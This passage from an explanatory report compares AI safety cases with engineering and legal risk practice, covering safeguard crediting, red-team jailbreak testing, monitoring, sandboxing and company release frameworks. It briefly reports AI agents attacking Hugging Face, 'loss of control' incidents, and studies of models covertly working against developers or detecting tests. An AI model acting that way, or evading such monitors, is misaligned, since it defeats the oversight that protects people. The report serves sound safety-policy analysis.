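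Worse, the same sensor might also control the filling, so that a stuck sensor causes the overflow and disables both protections against it. In that case the safety case should give neither layer any credit.

| What engineers know about the sensor | Credit for the layers | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer has its own | Both, a thousandfold in total | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared, and fails 1 time in 200 | Both, with the shared failures counted | About 1 in 1,800 |
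| Shared, with an unknown failure rate | Only the better layer, a hundredfold | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared, and its failure starts the overflow | None | 1 in 10 |

A layer gets credit only if it can stop the accident on its own. It must also be independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer, and an auditor must be able to check that it works. An alarm and the operator who responds to it count as one layer because neither stops the overflow without the other.

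The method also caps credit. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, credits an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, even if its owner's records suggest it does better. An operator who needs a larger reduction must install a dedicated safety system that meets a safety integrity level. Level 1 corresponds to a reduction of between tenfold and a hundredfold. Each higher level multiplies that range by ten and requires stricter design and testing.

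The same reasoning applies to the invented AI model, whose risk must fall a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose the developer has good evidence that refusal training and an output filter each cut the risk tenfold. The model just meets the limit if the two fail independently, but if the same jailbreaks get past both, the developer can claim only a tenfold reduction, which leaves the risk ten times too high. AI safeguards may well share such weaknesses, so evidence about each one separately is not enough.

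### Engineers also start without the protections

A safety case can credit mitigations without crediting them from the start. Feakins and colleagues explain that, with safety integrity levels, engineers first assess the risk, then set the level that the protection must reach, and only then work out how to achieve it.

The U.S. Department of Energy standard described earlier, DOE-STD-3009, uses the first assessment in a similar way. Analysts calculate the radiation dose a person at the site boundary would receive if no control worked. If the dose would exceed 25 rem, about eighty years of natural background radiation, the facility must have "safety class" controls, the grade with the strictest design and maintenance requirements. Below that level, a lower grade may be enough. The analysts then repeat the calculation with the controls included to check that they are adequate.

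Nuclear reactor designers use a related method called design-basis analysis. They assume that a serious fault has already happened, such as a complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the core, without arguing about how unlikely it is. They must then show that the plant's safety systems would cope even if one of their components failed at the same time. Equipment below the required grade gets no credit, even if it would probably help. Designers do count the safety systems that meet the grade, so the analysis is only partly unmitigated. In Britain, inspectors also expect designers to rank each safety function largely by what would happen if it failed, so that the most dangerous failures get the best protection.

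Engineering and European nature law both begin with an assessment that ignores the protections, but they use the result differently. Under Article 6, the result determines whether a full assessment takes place. A nuclear facility gets a full assessment anyway, and the initial result determines how strong the protections must be and how much proof they need.

This order is useful even when everyone expects the system to pass. Before testing any safeguards, the developer of the invented model would have to write down that it needs at least a hundredfold reduction. Without that target, the developer would be tempted to measure the safeguards first and then argue that whatever they achieved was enough.

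### The kinds of argument in an AI safety case

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) produced an early and influential classification of arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They expect developers to rely on later categories in this classification as systems become more capable.

| Argument | Its claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | No safeguards |
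| Control | The system could not cause one given the measures around it | Restrictions such as monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Training, and evidence that good behaviour will last |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | A prior argument that the advisers are trustworthy |

In effect, an inability argument is an unmitigated analysis with a reassuring result.

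Developers who want to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe start with a red team (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses). The red team works out how users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. It then designs "proxy tasks" that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do, but that are easier to test than the plans themselves. Developers train the model specifically to do these tasks, for instance on human demonstrations. If it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. They also have to argue that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and that later improvements will not add it.

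The hardest claim to defend is that the red team devises plans as well as real attackers would. Outsiders may connect the model to software that the red team never considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest either arguing that such advances will be small, or monitoring them and reassessing the model when they arrive.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for hacking. It starts with the easiest ways a model might cause harm, on the theory that a model that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage harder ones. In one scenario, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer uses hacking exercises to show that the model cannot raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The paper also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might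 not support a claim, such as exercises that do not resemble real attacks.

They could not extend this to unforeseen kinds of attack, because there is nothing to base an exercise on. For these, they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to respond. So even a safety case built on inability gives some credit to mitigations. They also chose not to put a number on acceptable risk, because they thought it would suggest more precision than current methods have.

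Others use numbers, but these vary widely. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. For a deployment lasting a year, that is 10,000 times higher than the 1 in 10 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both figures are illustrations, and the two groups define catastrophe differently, but the gap is so large that the choice of figure alone could decide most safety cases. A developer could meet the looser figure with safeguards that fall far short of the stricter one.

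Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are valuable largely because they must be about outcomes. A developer that shows it ran the latest tests, or installed every safeguard it promised, must still explain why those steps make the system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from a group at the University of York, tries to connect the arguments about a model to the setting where people use it. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues, for each dangerous capability, either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These arguments support a larger one about the whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it. The top-level argument is an ethical one about whether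 benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected. The group would not accept a case in which some people bore risk without benefit.

Habli and colleagues compare a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model to a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several things at once. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use the same model, a weakness in it affects all three. A mitigation that the hospital adds can count only in the hospital's own safety case, which is a reason to fix the weakness in the model itself.

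### A safety case that relies on safeguards

Inability arguments stop working once a model has a dangerous ability. Developers then need explicit mitigations and a safety case for them, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant whose safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

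The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt this work, so the testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

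The developer then converts that effort into risk by estimating how many novices would attempt an attack, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time. It makes these estimates first without the assistant, then with the assistant but no safeguards, and finally with both. In the last case, attackers have less time for the attack itself because they spend some of it evading the safeguards.

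The following invented figures show how this works. Suppose 100 novices a year each spend six months trying to build a weapon.

- Without the assistant, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 a year.
- With an unprotected assistant, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000 and the expected number to 0.1 a year.
- With safeguards that take five months to get past, each novice has only one month of real help. If that gives a 1 in 50,000 chance, the expected number is 0.002 a year.

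The safety case can credit the safeguards with a fiftyfold reduction even though every one of these novices eventually got past them, because a safeguard does not have to be unbreakable to count.

The paper's final figure, here 0.001 attacks a year, is the risk the assistant adds compared with a world without it. This is marginal risk, so the earlier warning about baselines applies.

The hypothetical developer also promises to keep testing after release, and to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The example assumes the developer can do so within a month, a period chosen only for illustration. Unlike the promised adjustments in the Dutch nitrogen case, this promise receives credit, but the developer must support it with evidence and estimate the harm that could occur if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that month.

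This makes the unmitigated risk important again. If the invented model's safeguards failed completely, its risk would return to 1 in 1,000 a year. At a steady rate, that risk would use up a year's allowance of 1 in 100,000 in less than four days. Taking a month to respond would be far too slow, unless attacks take so long to prepare that the developer could interrupt them. A developer with a less dangerous model could respond more slowly.

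### Whether it is too late to start with a finished model

Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases are useful for AI, but they think AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases justify a model after its developer has finished it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not simply because test planes don't crash. Engineers do test engines against bird strikes, but these tests are only one part of the safety argument.

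An AI developer working in that way would consider the danger of biological weapons before training, when it could still filter the training data. It would explain its decision about filtering in the safety case, along with later decisions about training, release and monitoring. British regulators take the same view of physical plant. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* attaches particular importance to safety from the choice of a concept through to the detailed specifications.

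Timing also affects the ALARP test. Removing dangerous papers from a training set may be cheap before training begins. Afterwards, it may require retraining the model at enormous expense, so the developer can more easily argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A regulator who first sees the safety case at release could accept a higher residual risk because the developer waited to address it.

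The criticism is fair, but the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Aerospace engineers understand how a wing's shape affects its lift, whereas AI developers have much less idea how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour, so they depend more on testing the result. Neither design records nor test results are strong enough evidence alone, which is a reason to collect both.

Some critics object to safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence about risk. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could make one convincing argument, before or after mitigation, and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk, and that engineers keep reassessing military equipment until it goes out of service. They concede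 that a bad safety case can become a paper exercise that only confirms what its authors already believed. AI safety cases may be particularly vulnerable, since none of the work on them that they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

They are less convincing about the most extreme risks. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a risk owner may deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

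But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate. ALARP would then require the developer to keep spending forever, or never to release the model. The test gives a usable answer only if someone first assigns the catastrophe a finite value. At the 2001 figure of £1 million per death, the loss of 8 billion lives comes to £8 quadrillion. A measure that cut the annual chance of that loss by 1 in a million would be worth £8 billion a year, before adding anything for gross disproportion or for future generations. A developer could compare that sum with the cost of a safeguard.

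A fixed upper limit on probability avoids the multiplication, and the British framework has one alongside ALARP. But such a limit does not settle every case, because HSE recognises that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

### Whether a safety case can handle attackers

Unlike a stuck sensor, attackers look for the moment when they can do the most damage. Safety cases originally dealt with accidents, and engineers have usually treated security as a separate subject. Feakins and colleagues mention this history when they question the idea of a "national security safety case".

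The difficulty comes partly from tradition, but also from attackers, who can make many attempts. Suppose an AI model has two independent safeguards, one that misses 1 harmful prompt in 10 and another that misses 1 in 100, so that only 1 in 1,000 gets past both. Those odds would be good for a fuel tank that needs protecting once in ten years, but someone who can try 1,000 different prompts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. An assessor can't infer much about safety from the failure rate per prompt without also knowing how many attempts an attacker will make.

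The misuse case measures a safeguard by how much time attackers spend getting past it, instead of by its failure rate. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices it represents, and must have competitive resources and a good incentive to succeed. After release, the team keeps looking for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets, as real users would. The developer updates the risk estimate as new attacks appear.

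Nuclear security has an older precedent. Regulators specify a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a site must be able to resist, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders. The operator then designs and tests its defences against that description. This makes clear which attackers the defences are supposed to stop, but it does not prove that the site is safe from everyone.

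The misuse safety case covers only attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. For everyone else, the developer has to show separately that the assistant adds no risk of this kind. That claim may be reasonable for experts who already know what they could learn from the assistant, but it is much harder to believe for a skilled group that lacks one piece of knowledge and can spend months getting it.

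Continued testing also helps only if the developer can act on the results. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open-source model, because people can copy it and pass it on. A safety case for such a model could not credit future patches or account bans. It would have to rely on protections that still work when an attacker has a private copy and unlimited time.

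## What AI developers and AI laws now require

AI companies have written release rules that combine the precautionary and safety-case approaches. Most legislators have let the companies decide what those rules say and required them to publish the rules. The rules differ in whether a developer must first assess the model without safeguards, what proof it must give that the safeguards work, and how low the residual risk must be.

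### OpenAI's scorecard and its replacement

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff would score each model before and after mitigations in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each score would be low, medium, high or critical. In the CBRN category, a model scored medium if it gave meaningful help to existing experts, and high if it enabled someone with only an introductory biology course to create a threat.

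To score a model without mitigations, testers looked for the "worst known case", partly by training a version of the model for the particular kind of misuse. They then ran the same tests on the version with mitigations. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with mitigations was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. A model that scored high without mitigations could therefore be released if mitigations lowered its score to medium.

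A model that scored high before mitigations needed stronger protection against theft, whatever its score after mitigations, because someone who stole a copy could get around the safeguards.

But the scale measured what a model could do, not how likely anyone was to be harmed. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test can look incapable, even if a determined user could get the answers out of it. OpenAI promised to look for the worst known case in the mitigated model too, so that model's score depended on how hard the testers tried.

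In April 2025 the company replaced the second score with a broader judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. Testers measure the model's capability using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They treat the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. A High model significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.
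3. If it has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, present evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The report is a short safety case. It might claim, for example, that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

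OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

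OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second score. Monitoring and account bans can prevent harm without making a model less capable, so a capability score gives them too little credit. But the new acceptance criterion, that risk be "sufficiently" small, is vaguer, and outsiders can't check it the way they could have checked whether a model scored medium.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further mitigations. When it accepts a risk, it must record why, and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. The company also says it estimates both the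 probability and the severity of harm from CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not publish the probability it would accept, so the developer of the invented model could not tell from this framework whether its 1 in a million is low enough.

Assessing capability first works better for some dangers than others. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand. That may be right, since a propaganda campaign depends on its audience and the accounts that spread it. But OpenAI would then be relying on a mitigation without first having a good measure of the danger.

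### When nobody can rule out the danger

Capability tests are often inconclusive. A model may answer written questions about pathogens very well, while nobody knows how much those answers would help a novice in a laboratory. The developer can wait for proof that the model is dangerous, or it can use precautionary classification, which means treating the model as dangerous until the developer can rule that out.

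In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied them because it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models. The protections included defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025).

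OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High in biology and released it with the matching safeguards.

This has since become general practice at OpenAI, which describes it as part of the safety margin it applies when deciding whether to accept a risk. The company has also applied it to unreleased models. In December 2025, it was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. If the company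 had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under weaker rules.

Google leaves a margin differently, by setting an alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in early 2025. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on mitigations.

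Precautionary classification, in which doubt about what a model can do counts against its release, closely resembles screening under *Waddenzee*. The next stage, the safety case, differs. Under *Waddenzee*, reasonable doubt about the protective measures would stop a project, whereas an AI company may release a model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, even if some doubt about them remains.

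That combination can be reasonable. Treating a harmless model as dangerous mainly costs the developer some money and frustrates biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses, while the opposite mistake could kill many people. The developer also avoids spending months on laboratory studies to learn exactly how capable the model is. By the time those studies finished, it might have a newer model to test.

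But a developer who says "we cannot rule it out" has not estimated the risk. Suppose the developer of the invented model knew only that its unmitigated risk was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The model would meet the limit without safeguards at the lower figure, but would need a hundredfold reduction at the higher one. A cautious developer would build safeguards for the higher figure. Labelling the model dangerous would achieve very little if the developer then assumed that the danger was slight.

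Another problem is that an AI company may classify its model and then approve its own safeguards. Coillte, the forestry company that screened its own cable, was in a similar position, although an AI company acts against its commercial interest when it classifies its model cautiously.

### Rules that apply before release

Precautionary classification is a fairly small burden when the developer already has the safeguards it needs, but a much larger one when nobody has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered the second case for Critical models by requiring a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Until then, no safeguard could count, because there was no standard for it to meet. This comes close to the proof rule, except that OpenAI writes the standard and can therefore end the halt itself.

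OpenAI began to face this problem with Astra. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its reasons included the new evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Work on Astra could continue only under the strictest security rules, and many tasks remained paused because they did not yet meet those rules.

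OpenAI also introduced a rule for when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, doubt does count against continuing, as it would under *Waddenzee*. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

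When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. The halt clause therefore allowed the company to go further with Critical models, but only after it developed a new standard. This requirement is of little use unless the standard is demanding.

By the end of September, OpenAI wanted developers to justify training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

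OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI recommends that developers penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and stop a run if certain limits are exceeded. It also recommends using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the sealed computer environment used for training, and find gaps in it. Its other recommendations are to store records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter, and to use monitoring that automatically pauses a run when it detects serious misbehaviour.

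These proposals partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases only for finished models. A developer that must justify continuing a training run has to consider safety while it can still change the training. But it would not have to justify its choice of data before training began, when removing dangerous biology papers is easiest.

In November, OpenAI described reviews at each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as intended, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider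 access.

This is a practical way for the company to give the least tested protection little weight at first and more as evidence accumulates. But a mistake about alignment does the most damage in the later stages, because the model is no longer isolated. The evidence therefore needs to improve at least as fast as access widens.

The reviews seem to affect releases, as OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company has also agreed to let outsiders examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR, which evaluates AI models, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for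 gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These organisations could expose a weak safety case, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. For the first, they would have to show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Requiring proof before the dangerous capability exists would avoid the temptation to approve an expensive finished model, but developers would have to test their safeguards on weaker models and argue that they will also work on a stronger one.

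### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's main competitors use the same broad approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two directly relevant features: testing intended to reveal a model's full capabilities, and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the mitigations are ready.

Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause development. Under the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not provide. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has no such unconditional promise, and whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company also began publishing Risk Reports, in which it explains how a model's capabilities, the threats and the active mitigations fit together,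 and assesses the overall level of risk.

Readers of those reports may learn more about residual risk than readers of the old policy could, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risk is high. The old promise was easier to understand, but it committed Anthropic to stopping, at great loss to itself, while competitors carried on. Anthropic concluded that it should not make that promise alone.

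Google DeepMind requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its "critical capability levels". The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a company body to find that case adequate before general release. The September 2025 version added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Under both versions, the company assesses capability first and then credits mitigations in the safety case. Neither version sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk.

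Meta's February 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's old scorecard. Meta considers whether a model would help someone carry out a particular catastrophe, such as a biological attack. It will not release a "high" risk model, or continue developing a "critical" one, unless mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate". The model must contribute something that other tools do not, so Meta's categories measure marginal risk more than total risk.

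### Whether the companies ask what risk remains

Some critics think all of these frameworks fail to address the most important question. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five of them: OpenAI's 2023 framework and early-2025 documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the review as part of a series, but the three write for themselves.

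They argue that a developer should estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate, detect, or adequately mitigate a dangerous capability. It should then estimate the residual risk and stop if the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They found no framework that stated an acceptable level of residual risk or set out a plan to quantify it.

Their most useful distinction is between identifying risks and estimating total risk. A company can list ten ways its model might cause a catastrophe and guard well against each, but miss an eleventh that is more dangerous than any of them. Crediting those safeguards does not lower the risk from the eleventh. They say petroleum industry investigators treat this as a normal problem and try to document previously unknown risks after accidents and near misses.

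Collman and colleagues' criticism was slightly too strong even for the documents they reviewed. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had a column for risk after mitigation, and the company allowed release only if that risk was medium or below. Meta also named the category a model had to reach. Both companies therefore considered the remaining risk and set a limit on it. But their categories described how much a model could help an attacker, not the probability of a catastrophe, so neither company gave the number Collman and colleagues wanted.

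Later documents address more of the criticism. OpenAI must assess residual risk in its Safeguards Reports, and its 2026 governance framework provides for probability estimates. The company treats capability test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which responds to the complaint that developers confuse measured abilities with actual ones. Google DeepMind now explicitly decides whether risk is acceptable, and Anthropic assesses overall risk in its Risk Reports.

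These three companies therefore now ask what risk remains, but the criticism still holds on two points. They do not commit in advance to a number at which they would stop. A safety margin for known threats is also not an estimate of the risk from unknown ones, and OpenAI's governance framework is explicitly about "foreseeable" risks.

Goemans and colleagues feared false precision, but the MIRI reviewers prefer a guess that others can criticise to an unstated assumption. They also expect an honest estimate to show that continued development is reckless, though readers can want the estimate without sharing that expectation. A company that says a risk is acceptable must have some idea of its size, and outsiders can judge the decision much better if the company tells them what it is.

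### What the law requires

The law adds outside enforcement, though often only of a company's own promises.

| Rule | Is capability assessed first? | Proof required of safeguards | Limit on residual risk | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider must first identify known and foreseeable risks | Tests against measures chosen in advance | "Acceptable", for each hazard and overall | Yes |
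| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, using tiers of capability | Evidence, with a margin in case safeguards fail | The developer's own criterion | Yes, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish its method | The developer must explain how it reviews them | None | No general power to block |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | None | No general power to block |
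| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Mandatory tests | Reviews by independent evaluators | No imminent risk of a specified disaster | Yes |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. The provider must reduce risk in the order that ISO/IEC recommend, starting with safer design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a provider cannot approve many small risks without considering their combined effect.

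The provider normally makes that judgement itself, although authorities can order an unsafe system off the market. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, so the first will not apply until December 2027.

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Developers who follow the European Commission's voluntary code must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on capability, and explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, tests underestimate its capabilities, or people defeat the mitigations. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add mitigations, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

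The code therefore requires developers to assess a model's capabilities and lets them count mitigations, but gives mitigations less weight when there is doubt about them. Each developer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it must show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

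California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, mitigate them, and check before deployment whether the mitigations are adequate. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law sets no maximum level of risk and does not require state approval before release.

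A developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet the disclosure requirement, so its promise not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels now has legal force. However, the state would find it hard to prove a breach because OpenAI has not said what level is acceptable. A precise limit would make a breach easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

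California can also sue after something goes wrong. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the company had had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Such a suit may change a company's behaviour, but it cannot undo harm that a release has already caused.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a legal limit on residual risk, although judges would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

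Newman and colleagues object to letting companies set their own risk thresholds. They point out that food and drug makers do not make the final decision on whether their products are safe, and argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds for AI. They want each threshold to mark the point at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with a margin for uncertainty. Outsiders would then decide which models need safeguards, though developers might still choose what those safeguards are.

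In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above a certain computing threshold, according to the Financial Express. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and the automation of AI research. He compared AI to aircraft and medicines, and wanted the government to be able to block systems that failed. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes the draft bill that followed in October. The bill would let officials block a release if they determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

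The bill would give American officials a power they lack under the state laws, but the word "imminent" could make it hard to use. A biological attack might take a novice many months to prepare, so a model could greatly increase the danger without making an attack imminent. Officials would also have to find that the danger exists, which reverses the burden of proof in *Waddenzee*. Uncertainty about whether a model's safeguards would hold would therefore count in favour of release.

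## Whether promised controls work in practice: evidence from other regulated fields

Most of the rules described so far let a developer count its safeguards at some stage, on the assumption that they will exist and that people will use them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has argued for about six years with companies, unions and environmental groups over whether to assume the same about workers' respirators and gloves.

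The dispute arises under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA has had to evaluate chemicals already on the market. It first decides, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" under its conditions of use. If the chemical does, EPA writes a risk management rule, which can ban some uses and require protective measures for others. Counting respirators in the first decision resembles counting silt controls at screening, as Coillte did in *People Over Wind*, because in both cases a favourable answer ends the procedure.

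### Risk with and without a respirator

EPA completed its first ten evaluations between June 2020 and January 2021. In them it calculated workers' risk with and without protective equipment, typically by comparing workers' exposure with the exposure at which studies had found harm.

Suppose a vapour becomes harmful at 480 parts per million (ppm) in air, and the agency wants workers to breathe at most one-thirtieth of that, a safety margin of 30. A worker who breathes 80 ppm has a margin of 6, so her job poses an unreasonable risk. A respirator that lets in one twenty-fifth of the vapour would cut her exposure to 3.2 ppm and raise the margin to 150. The agency's finding therefore depends on whether it believes she wears the respirator.

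EPA satisfied the assess-first rule by calculating both figures, but it still had to decide which one should count. For methylene chloride, a solvent common in paint strippers, it chose the lower risk figure. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* explains that the 2020 determination followed a 2017 procedure under which EPA assumed that workers used protective equipment adequately. The agency still found an unreasonable health risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined.

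In 2022, under a new administration, EPA withdrew the assumption and replaced its finding. It now attributed the unreasonable risk to 52 of the 53 uses, so its earlier assumption about protective equipment had changed the result for five. It also began to judge the chemical "as a whole" instead of use by use.

The dispute over these five uses matters because a finding that a use is safe has legal consequences. EPA then has no basis under TSCA for regulating that use, so it cannot require the respirators it counted when making the finding. The finding also overrides state restrictions on the same use, according to a separate article in the National Law Review. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces workplace safety rules, would still protect workers, but EPA would be relying on another agency to make sure that its own assumption about respirators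 stayed true.

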